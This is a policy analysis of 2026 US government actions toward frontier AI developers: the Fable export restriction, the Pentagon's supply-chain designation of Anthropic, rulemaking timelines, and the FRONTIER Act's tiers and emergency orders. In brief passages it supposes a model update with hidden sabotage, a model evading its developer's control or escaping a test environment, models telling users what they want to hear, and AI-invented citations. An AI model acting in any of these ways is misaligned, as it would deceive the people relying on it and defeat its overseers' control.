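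Legion argues that the department exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the 1977 emergency powers statute. It also says that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress protected from controls under the emergency statute. The department did not cite that statute in the letter, but the argument could still apply because Congress also barred the department from using section 4817 to control anything protected in this way. No court has decided whether an AI model counts as informational material.

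The court had apparently not ruled on the merits by early December. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so it has a good argument that the court has nothing left to decide.

Legion could answer with *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not end a man's lawsuit simply by taking him off the No Fly List, because it had not shown that it would keep him off. Kessler's testimony could also help Legion. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

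### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, while Fable was still offline. Instead, it released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Axios reported that the administration approved a broad launch by July 8.

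The administration reportedly finished the framework under Executive Order 14409 in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters in practice because Anthropic had let a British government institute test Fable before the launch.

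*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, the paper reasons, so a request carried an implied threat. It adds that secret standards would let a President favor a political ally or a company in which he had invested. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion about licensing.

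A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The administration can point out that no law penalizes a developer for staying out, and that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. Defenders also benefit from having a few days to fix their software before everyone gets a powerful hacking tool.

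Anthropic had worked with the government before releasing Fable, and the dispute was about a technique that someone found afterwards, so the June letter does not clearly support the claim that the government punishes companies for refusing to take part. This helps the administration's case, because it suggests that the letter responded to a risk. It also showed developers that cooperating before a launch may not protect them after it.

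Kessler's answer is the best evidence for the critics. As head of the licensing bureau, he cited the department's power to restrict models as a reason for companies to follow the voluntary route. A developer that heard this would be reckless to treat a request as optional.

The framework is still not a licensing system in law, because a company that ignored it would break no rule until it received a letter. But the practical difference may be small for the few companies that make the most capable models. In some ways they are worse off than under a license, because a licensing statute would normally give them public criteria, a deadline and an appeal. OpenAI would struggle to bring a court case over GPT-5.6, because it had agreed to the government's request and there was no order for a judge to set aside.

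### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract worth up to $200 million, which the company won in July 2025. That fall the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

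On February 24, 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats implied conflicting views of Claude, as too dangerous to use and as too important to lose.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

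| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the military's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Government actions blocked on March 26 | Request to suspend the designation refused on April 8 |
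| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld by two votes to one, September 25 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

Her findings on the statute depended on the Pentagon's written record. The Pentagon's whole analysis was a four-page memo dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. The memo's main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped relying on that theory.

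The Pentagon also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

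The government focused more on future versions of Claude, arguing that Anthropic might deliver an update with hidden flaws and that the military could no longer trust the company to protect its models. As evidence, it cited Anthropic's public statements and an occasion when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and that any AI supplier could in theory hide a flaw. Anthropic had been stubborn in negotiations, but she saw no sign that it would commit sabotage.

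The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in building Claude further into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

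At the hearing in May, Katsas said that even setting aside the harsh rhetoric and the fear of a remote off switch, the Pentagon would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that every company's models are unpredictable. The government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might impose new restrictions later.

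The rulings do not formally conflict, because the statutes differ. An American company fits more easily under one statute's "any person" than under the other's "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about the Constitution and about how far to trust the Pentagon's predictions. Lin wanted evidence that this supplier was likely to do something wrong, whereas the majority in Washington accepted a general danger as sufficient, and considered it greater when the Pentagon did not trust the supplier.

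The argument for the Washington result is that a military can't wait for proof of sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a strong reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with. It is a weaker reason to officially label the company a security risk, which can frighten off customers who have nothing to do with the military.

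Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider punishment failed. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

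### Notice, reasons and review without a rule

Advance notice would also have helped the government. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic its memo before acting, the Pentagon would have learned that the company could not switch off an installed model. In August 2026, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, the appeals court in Washington held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and hear a response before it labels a company a security threat, unless it shows a particular need for urgency.

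The Commerce Department had a stronger reason to act quickly, because anyone who learned the technique could have used it on Fable that night. But by Sacks's account, officials had already asked Anthropic to fix the problem, so they had time for some discussion. A short written description of the technique would have delayed them by hours at most and shown whether the two sides were talking about the same thing.

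Written reasons also determine how much a court can review. Lin could check the Pentagon's reasons against the facts because the Pentagon had put them in a memo. The Commerce Department gave no reasons and was largely exempt from the APA, so a judge would have had very little to examine. An official who wants to avoid losing in court therefore has an incentive to write as little as possible. The lack of reasons also hurts other developers, who cannot tell which safeguards would have satisfied the department.

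A court can also be too slow to help. Anthropic got a temporary order against the Pentagon within weeks, but waited six months for a decision on the merits. The Fable restrictions lasted only 18 days. A company whose newest product is offline will usually bargain, as Anthropic did, and the government can then obtain promises that no statute requires. Anthropic's promises may well be sensible, but no court reviewed them, and Lutnick did not describe them in detail.

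Anthropic said in its statement on the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Several of the 2026 bills contain such emergency powers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler replied to a Republican critic that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

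The bureau could already do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical abilities that concern it and publish a control on them, using a category that the export regulations reserve for items not yet on the main list. The bureau could still skip public comment and would still have to show that remote use is an export. But every developer could read the control before releasing a model, and the control would apply equally to Anthropic and its competitors.

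## How long rulemaking takes and whether it can keep pace with AI

The Commerce Department restricted two AI models with a single letter. A regulation covering every developer would have taken much longer. Estimates of how long rulemaking takes range from about one year to nearly eight, depending on which rules researchers count and when they start measuring.

### How long rules have taken

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) reports that agencies had little data on the time or staff they spent on a rule, so the auditors reconstructed the histories of 16 rules from eight offices. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 significant standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency.

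The libertarian Cato Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, which hold opposite views of regulation, have both timed rules that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Cato examined 361 of them. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarizes Public Citizen's study. Academics have often studied one agency at a time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) timed Interior Department rules, and *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) relies on Wagner, Barnes and Peters's study of EPA air pollution standards.

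| Study | Rules | Clock starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules | Start of work | Average about 4 years, range 1 to nearly 14 |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Average 7 years 9 months, range 15 months to 19 years |
| Wagner and colleagues | 90 EPA standards | Start of work | Average 5.5 years, 4 of them before the proposal |
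| Public Citizen | Rules above $100 million | Listing in the government's agenda of planned rules | About 2.5 years, almost 4 at the EPA |
| Cato Institute | 361 rules above $100 million, 2005–2014 | Listing in the same agenda | Median 401 days; 46 percent under a year, 11 percent over five |
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal | Most within a year, the vast majority within two |

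Much of the variation comes from the starting point each study uses, since an agency can work on a rule for years before it publishes a proposal. The results of the two studies that start from the agenda still differ by more than a year. Part of the reason may be that Public Citizen seems to have reported an average, which a few very slow rules raise, while the Cato Institute reported a median.

Agencies also differ widely in how long they take to make rules. The Cato Institute found that the agency that runs Medicare typically needed just over a year and the EPA's air office two and a half years. OSHA, which expects strong opposition from industry and prepares for it, finished only four major rules in the period, and they took a decade on average.

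Rules move faster when the people in charge want them. In 2011 and 2012, agencies finished 61 major rules under two laws Congress had passed in 2010, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reform. The wording of the statute also matters. At the Interior Department, the median time from statute to draft rule was just over a year when Congress had ordered the rule, but many years when it had given the department more discretion, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020).

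### The ossification debate

Many legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified", or become so slow and costly that agencies avoid it. Thomas McGarity popularized the idea in a 1992 article. In this account, courts demanded longer explanations, presidents demanded economic analysis, and Congress added its own requirements, until by the late 1970s agencies could no longer write needed rules in a reasonable time.

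Yackee and Yackee tested this by comparing Interior rules from before and after 1976. The later rules should have taken much longer if the claim were right, but the difference was small. The earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes research on 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

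Pierce, who says he is not a neutral observer, replied that the Interior study looked at the wrong rules. He thinks ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules each year, so it is hard to see among thousands of routine ones. He also objected to measuring time only from the proposal. At the EPA, the work before a proposal took more than twice as long as the work after it. If the same were true at Interior, a rule that took two years from proposal to publication would have taken more than seven in total.

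He mostly blames the courts, whose requirements for proposed rules force an agency to finish nearly all its work before it asks for public comment. He contrasts this with a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, and it took the necessary measures within five years, less time than the EPA later needed for an average air standard.

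The Cato Institute's figures weaken Pierce's argument, because its sample contains only high-stakes rules and they still took a median of 13 months. But that sample includes yearly updates to Medicare payments, which have little in common with a new safety standard. In *Ossification's Demise?*, Johnson found that the EPA generally finished its rules within 1.5 to 2 years and that the strictest procedures added little time. Studies of finished rules leave out those an agency never started, and Johnson warned that the EPA might look fast because it was avoiding its most contentious rules.

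Economically significant rules that agencies finish faster appear more likely to lose in court, according to *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*.

Rulemaking procedure probably slows contested technical rules a great deal and most other rules very little. A binding rule on frontier AI would be both contested and technical, with wealthy opponents and new, disputed evidence. An agency could still finish it quickly if Congress ordered it and the White House wanted it.

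### A minimum timetable

Even after an agency finishes drafting a rule, it has to wait for other people. The table totals those waits for a major rule, both at the usual limits and when the process is rushed.

| Step | Usual limits | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | 90 days | 30 days |
| Public comment | 60 days | 30 days |
| White House review of the final rule | 90 days | 30 days |
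| Delay before the rule takes effect | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total | 300 days | 150 days |

Only the last wait is a minimum set by statute. White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, which would lower the usual total to about 270 days. Publication adds some of that time back. The Cato Institute's *Explaining Delays in Regulatory Publication* found an average of almost 17 days between White House approval and publication in its sample, and almost 46 days at the EPA. The Federal Register normally needs only three or four days, according to JD Supra, so agencies seem to cause most of this delay.

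These figures exclude the time it takes to write the proposal and answer the comments. HTI-5, the deregulatory health software rule that the administration wanted, took 303 days from published proposal to published final rule.

Suppose Congress gives an agency 180 days from the passage of a law to issue a final rule. The delay before the rule takes effect comes after that deadline, but the other three steps alone take 240 days at the usual limits. If the agency hurries, they take 90, which leaves 90 days to find experts, write the rule and respond to comments. That might be enough for a simple reporting form, but for tests of dangerous capabilities, the agency would probably need permission from Congress to issue an interim final rule.

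AI companies release models faster than agencies finish rules. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A 300-day rulemaking that reached the White House on the day of the first release would end on April 5, 2027.

This comparison makes rulemaking look worse than it is, because a rule does not have to name a model. A duty to report serious incidents would apply unchanged to both versions of Fable. Numbers and test methods written into a rule go out of date much faster than duties like this one.

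### When an agency misses a deadline

Agencies miss statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them, according to several studies cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Rules with a deadline still come out a few months sooner on average than rules without one. The difference was larger at OSHA, where nine standards with a timetable from Congress or a court took 55 months on average, about half as long as the agency's other standards. Congress had excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedure, so the deadlines do not explain the whole difference.

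If an agency misses a deadline, someone usually has to sue to make it act. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires the action, and judges read the law's wording closely. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, and more than six years later it had not decided whether to change them. A court refused to order a decision because the law required the department to review its procedures but did not plainly require it to finish.

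If there is no deadline, most courts weigh six factors from a 1984 case, including the length of the delay, any danger to health and the agency's other work. Judges often find delays of more than two or three years unreasonable. After OSHA had spent three years on a rule about ethylene oxide, a gas that endangered workers and their future children, a court gave it 30 days to publish a proposal. But in the 1984 case, which concerned telephone overcharges, the court tolerated a five-year delay.

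Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a firm deadline set by Congress. In a case about an endangered minnow, the federal appeals court in Denver held that a judge must order the agency to act. The appeals court in Washington weighs the circumstances before deciding whether to issue an order. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, the FDA admitted to that court that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The court refused to order the FDA to act, because an order would only have moved the company that sued ahead of others in the queue.

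A court can order an agency to act but cannot dictate the result, so an agency that dislikes its task can comply by issuing a weak rule. The limits on who can sue also favor a developer waiting for a decision on its license over someone who fears a future AI disaster.

Congress can reduce the need for lawsuits with a "hammer provision", a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Under a 1984 law, certain methods of disposing of hazardous waste would become illegal unless the EPA regulated them in time. Under a 1990 law, the FDA's proposed food labeling rules would become binding if the agency did not finish them within 24 months.

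Hammers, which are consequences that take effect by law if an agency misses a rulemaking deadline, generally work, but one case study found that they led an agency to neglect other duties and rush scientific questions. For AI, Congress could forbid the release of covered models until an agency had issued testing rules, which would give developers a strong reason to want those rules soon. Congress could instead make the agency's proposed rule binding after a set date, but that would achieve nothing if a reluctant agency never proposed one.

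### Keeping a rule current

A rule can last longer if it requires a result and leaves the method open. Carmakers can redesign their rear-view cameras without asking NHTSA, as long as the image still meets the standard. Similarly, an agency could limit how often a model gives usable help with a weapon, without requiring any particular safeguard. But it would be difficult to test whether a model meets that limit. Developers who know the test questions can train a model to pass without making it safer in general, but if the agency keeps the questions secret, developers cannot easily check in advance whether they comply.

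Agencies can also adopt technical standards from outside bodies, and a 1995 statute generally requires them to do so where appropriate. Those bodies can revise a standard whenever they like. But under the rules of the Office of the Federal Register, a regulation adopts only the edition that the agency approved, so the agency needs a new rule to adopt a later one. OSHA adopted many such standards in its early years under a special, faster procedure, and GAO found that OSHA had never changed the vast majority of them, despite decades of new machinery.

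Адopting future editions of a standard automatically would be faster, but it would let a private body, possibly with large developers on its committees, rewrite federal law. As a compromise, the FDA publishes a list of standards that medical device makers may use to support their applications, and it can add a new edition by notice.

Even if Congress lets an agency change a threshold by regulation, the change may be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) points out that the EPA took three years to change one number in its limit on fine particles in the air. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

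Agencies can avoid this work by using a formula. Since 2015, Congress has required them to raise their maximum fines for inflation every year by a set formula, without asking for comments. AI has no index as widely accepted as the consumer price index, so requiring agencies to review the threshold regularly may be more practical. EPA officials told GAO that a similar requirement in the Clean Air Act had helped them set standards, whereas OSHA has no such requirement.

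A sunset date ends a rule unless the agency decides to keep it. In 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a direct final rule to add conditional sunset dates to 53 of its regulations, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Sunset dates are a good way to clear out unneeded rules, but a useful rule could expire because the agency was short of staff. New officials could also let an AI testing rule lapse without giving the reasons they would need under *State Farm* to repeal it.

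Finally, an agency can waive a rule for a product that the rule does not fit. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer whose design is equally safe. In 2020 it let Nuro build delivery robots without mirrors or a conventional windshield, since these are of little use without a driver. The decision took about 16 months. Waivers let a company try something new on a small scale, but they are slow if every product needs one. Without public criteria, an agency could also easily favor some companies over others.

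### Using AI to draft and repeal rules

Agencies have started using AI to speed up rulemaking. In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration in which Google's Gemini produced something like a proposed rule, ProPublica reported the next month. The document seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not published. Some employees worried that mistakes could injure people. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer people to catch errors.

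Other projects aim to find rules to repeal. The Treasury reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). The Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting office, proposed a much larger project in a presentation that leaked in July 2025. It planned to analyze more than 200,000 regulations with AI and eliminate half of them by January 2026. It expected to save "93% of Man Hours", according to a quote on the law blog Notice & Comment.

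According to the blog, the expected wave of repeals had not reached the White House. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* that the government's 2026 agenda lists 1,437 actions at the proposal stage and 985 at the final stage, which is within the recent range.

AI could save agencies a lot of time in the years of research and drafting before a proposal, but it would do little to shorten the waits that follow. Even if the Transportation Department met Zerzan's 30-day target for a major rule, the rule could still face 300 days of review, comment and delay.

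### Whose reasons are they?

Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies write with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The risk comes from an old requirement, described in Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), that an agency give its true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones made up afterwards. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

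Using AI to write a draft does not by itself violate this requirement, since officials have always signed documents their staff wrote. But officials must consider the evidence and adopt the reasoning as their own. If they chose an outcome and then asked a model for a justification, the agency would have the same problem as in the census case.

It would usually be hard to prove, because courts rarely let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision. Invented sources are easier to find. In 2026 a federal judge found that the Department of Health and Human Services had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) blames AI for them. The case was about invitations to apply for grants, but a regulation that relied on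 a nonexistent study would be at least as easy to challenge.

Ascher recommends treating a model like a capable junior employee whose work a manager must check. A lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but can't easily verify a model's output stating that it fits all of them. Models' answers also tend to match what users want to hear, so Ascher suggests that reviewers see the prompts as well as the answers. Caputo would go further and add a file on each AI system to the official record, covering its purpose, tests and version. This would help a court judge whether the agency had good reason to rely on the system. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but an official who can't explain a rule without the model has not really adopted the reasons for the rule.

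### Comments sorted and written by machines

Agencies are also developing tools that sort public comments, which could save months on a rule that draws 700,000 of them. But a tool might overlook a good objection, and the Supreme Court suspended the EPA's ozone plan over a single unanswered comment. Staff would have to read every comment themselves to be certain that a tool had missed nothing. Ascher suggests testing the tool on past rulemakings, for which the agency already has its own analysis, and checking its summaries against a sample of important comments on the new rule.

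Machines can write comments too, although the best-documented cases are several years old. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write about 1,000 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho, and people could not reliably tell them from real ones. According to GAO's web page *Federal Rulemaking*, agencies do not always ensure that comments are authentic.

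Copies of the same letter do little harm, but current AI models can give every comment a different technical argument. The agency has to answer significant comments even if a machine wrote them. A company that opposed a testing rule could cheaply send a small AI office thousands of plausible objections. The office would need AI to find the few that mattered, and enough experts to notice if the AI had picked the wrong ones.

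## How the 2026 AI bills divide decisions between Congress and an agency

Several proposals in Congress would replace letters and voluntary agreements with a statute on frontier models. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis, the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft the two released in June.

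The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is much shorter. Congress would decide who must comply, what counts as a catastrophe and the penalties for violations, and would leave most of the rest to a new under secretary of Commerce. Trahan proposed revisions in November, so parts of the July text described here may change.

### What Congress would fix in the statute

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that its developer trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers fall into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the tier below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months.

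| Tier | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and report regularly on risks from models in internal use |
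| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier covers about five companies. The June draft applied a $500 million revenue threshold and no other test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales could therefore have trained a frontier model without taking on any duties. The lowest tier in the FRONTIER Act has no revenue test, which closes that gap.

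Congress would also define "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
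- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million each per day. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue in court to collect it. Requiring a lawsuit avoids the problem in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that an agency could not impose fines for fraud through its own hearings because the defendant had a right to a jury.

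Because the statute describes the reporting duty in this much detail, a developer that objected to reporting an incident could not argue that an agency had invented the duty, so the major questions doctrine would be little help. The developer would have to challenge the statute itself, most likely by arguing that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has used that argument against several state internet laws.

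### Three regulations in 180 days

The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and the changes to a model or framework big enough to trigger new duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this power "narrow". All the regulations would go through ordinary notice and comment.

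Even at its fastest, that process leaves an agency about 90 days to write a rule and answer the comments, and one new office would have to do this for three rules at once. Interim final rules would have made this easier, but the bill does not authorize them.

The FRONTIER Act also does little to set up the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only text establishing the office is a definition. The act authorizes no money, though it lets the under secretary charge large developers a fee to cover only the cost of the registry. The June draft built on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already exists within Commerce. The draft authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

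A court would probably reject an argument that a definition is not enough to create an office, because under the definition the Secretary of Commerce "shall" appoint the under secretary, and the Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint lower-ranking officers. The Secretary could also dismiss the under secretary at will, so the arrangement fits *Trump v. Slaughter*.

If the under secretary missed the deadline for the licensing regulation, large developers would still have to publish a framework within a year of enactment. But they would not have to hire a verifier until one year after the under secretary first licensed one that could take on the work. An administration that disliked this requirement could postpone it indefinitely by licensing nobody. A court could order the under secretary to issue the overdue regulation, but persuading a judge to order a license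 for a particular applicant would be much harder.

### Can the under secretary set real safety standards?

According to the sponsors' summary, a developer's framework must conform to the under secretary's minimum requirements, but the bill itself does not require this. Its section on frameworks lists what a framework must cover without mentioning the regulation, and the fines apply to violations of that section. A developer could therefore cover every item on Congress's list, ignore the regulation, and argue that it had broken no rule that carries a penalty.

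The government would reply that Congress cannot have ordered "minimum requirements" that nobody has to meet. A judge might well agree, but judges who look for the best reading of a statute start with its words rather than a summary. Congress avoided this doubt in vehicle safety by expressly banning the sale of cars that fail a standard, and the sponsors could fix this bill with one sentence.

Even with that sentence, it is unclear how strict the requirements could be. Suppose the under secretary prohibited the release of any model that gave usable help with a biological weapon in more than one test in a thousand. The government could point out that a framework means protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that Congress specifically ordered a regulation on this subject. Hickman and Wildermuth would count that order as a specific grant of authority, which should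 leave the agency some discretion.

The developer would have the better argument. Under the bill, a framework must describe the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer" and how the developer decides whether to release a model, which suggests Congress meant to leave both choices to the company. The bill also gives the Secretary the power to stop a model, and requires a written finding and a hearing. A court would be reluctant to let a lower official stop a model through a regulation without either step. A regulation on how thoroughly to test a model, or how to protect its weights, would be much safer from legal challenge.

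The FRONTIER Act would require a company to have a plan, follow it and submit it to outside criticism. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and allied organizations asked Senate leaders to go further and have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. If Congress wants an official to decide what level of safety is enough, it needs to state that in the statute.

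The bill also lacks a general "housekeeping" clause authorizing rules to carry it out, which could have helped clarify definitions. For example, a developer must report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, but the bill does not define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads it as including every escape from a testing environment. A developer might read it as covering only a model that nobody can shut down. The under secretary could publish guidance, but courts would have to settle the meaning.

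### The computation threshold can only go up

The bill lets the under secretary "increase" the computation threshold of 10^26 and the dollar amounts in the financial tests. It does not authorize decreases, so a regulation that lowered the computation threshold would be unlawful.

This fits poorly with the goal stated in the same section. The under secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would have no duties under the bill.

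There is a reasonable case for allowing only increases in the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will eventually cross 10^26, and small developers can plan more easily if they know that no official can bring them under the law later. But the money tests already spare small companies the expensive duties. At the lowest tier, a developer would mainly have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents, a modest burden for a company whose model could help kill 50 people.

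*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting the under secretary lower the threshold instead of raising it. Allowing both would be better. The bill's goal would serve as the intelligible principle that the Constitution requires, and Congress could add a floor, such as 10^25, to reassure small developers.

The provision for raising the threshold also has a minor drafting error. It cites subsections of the definitions by letter, but they are numbered. The letters match the numbers in order, so a judge would almost certainly correct the error, but a developer that wanted delay could still base an objection on it.

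### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, which the Secretary must explain in writing |
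| Day 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| By day 10 | The developer may ask for a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary holds the hearing and rules on it |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order ends. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding while the provisional one is still in force |
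| 90 days after a final order | The final order ends unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding |

If the developer waited until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary used all 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. The Secretary must also lift an order once the risk has passed. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

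Each part of this procedure addresses a problem in the government's dealings with Anthropic. Congress would grant the power expressly, so officials would not have to rely on a broad reading of an export statute. The written finding would give a judge something to check, which the June letter did not. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and bear the burden of justifying it.

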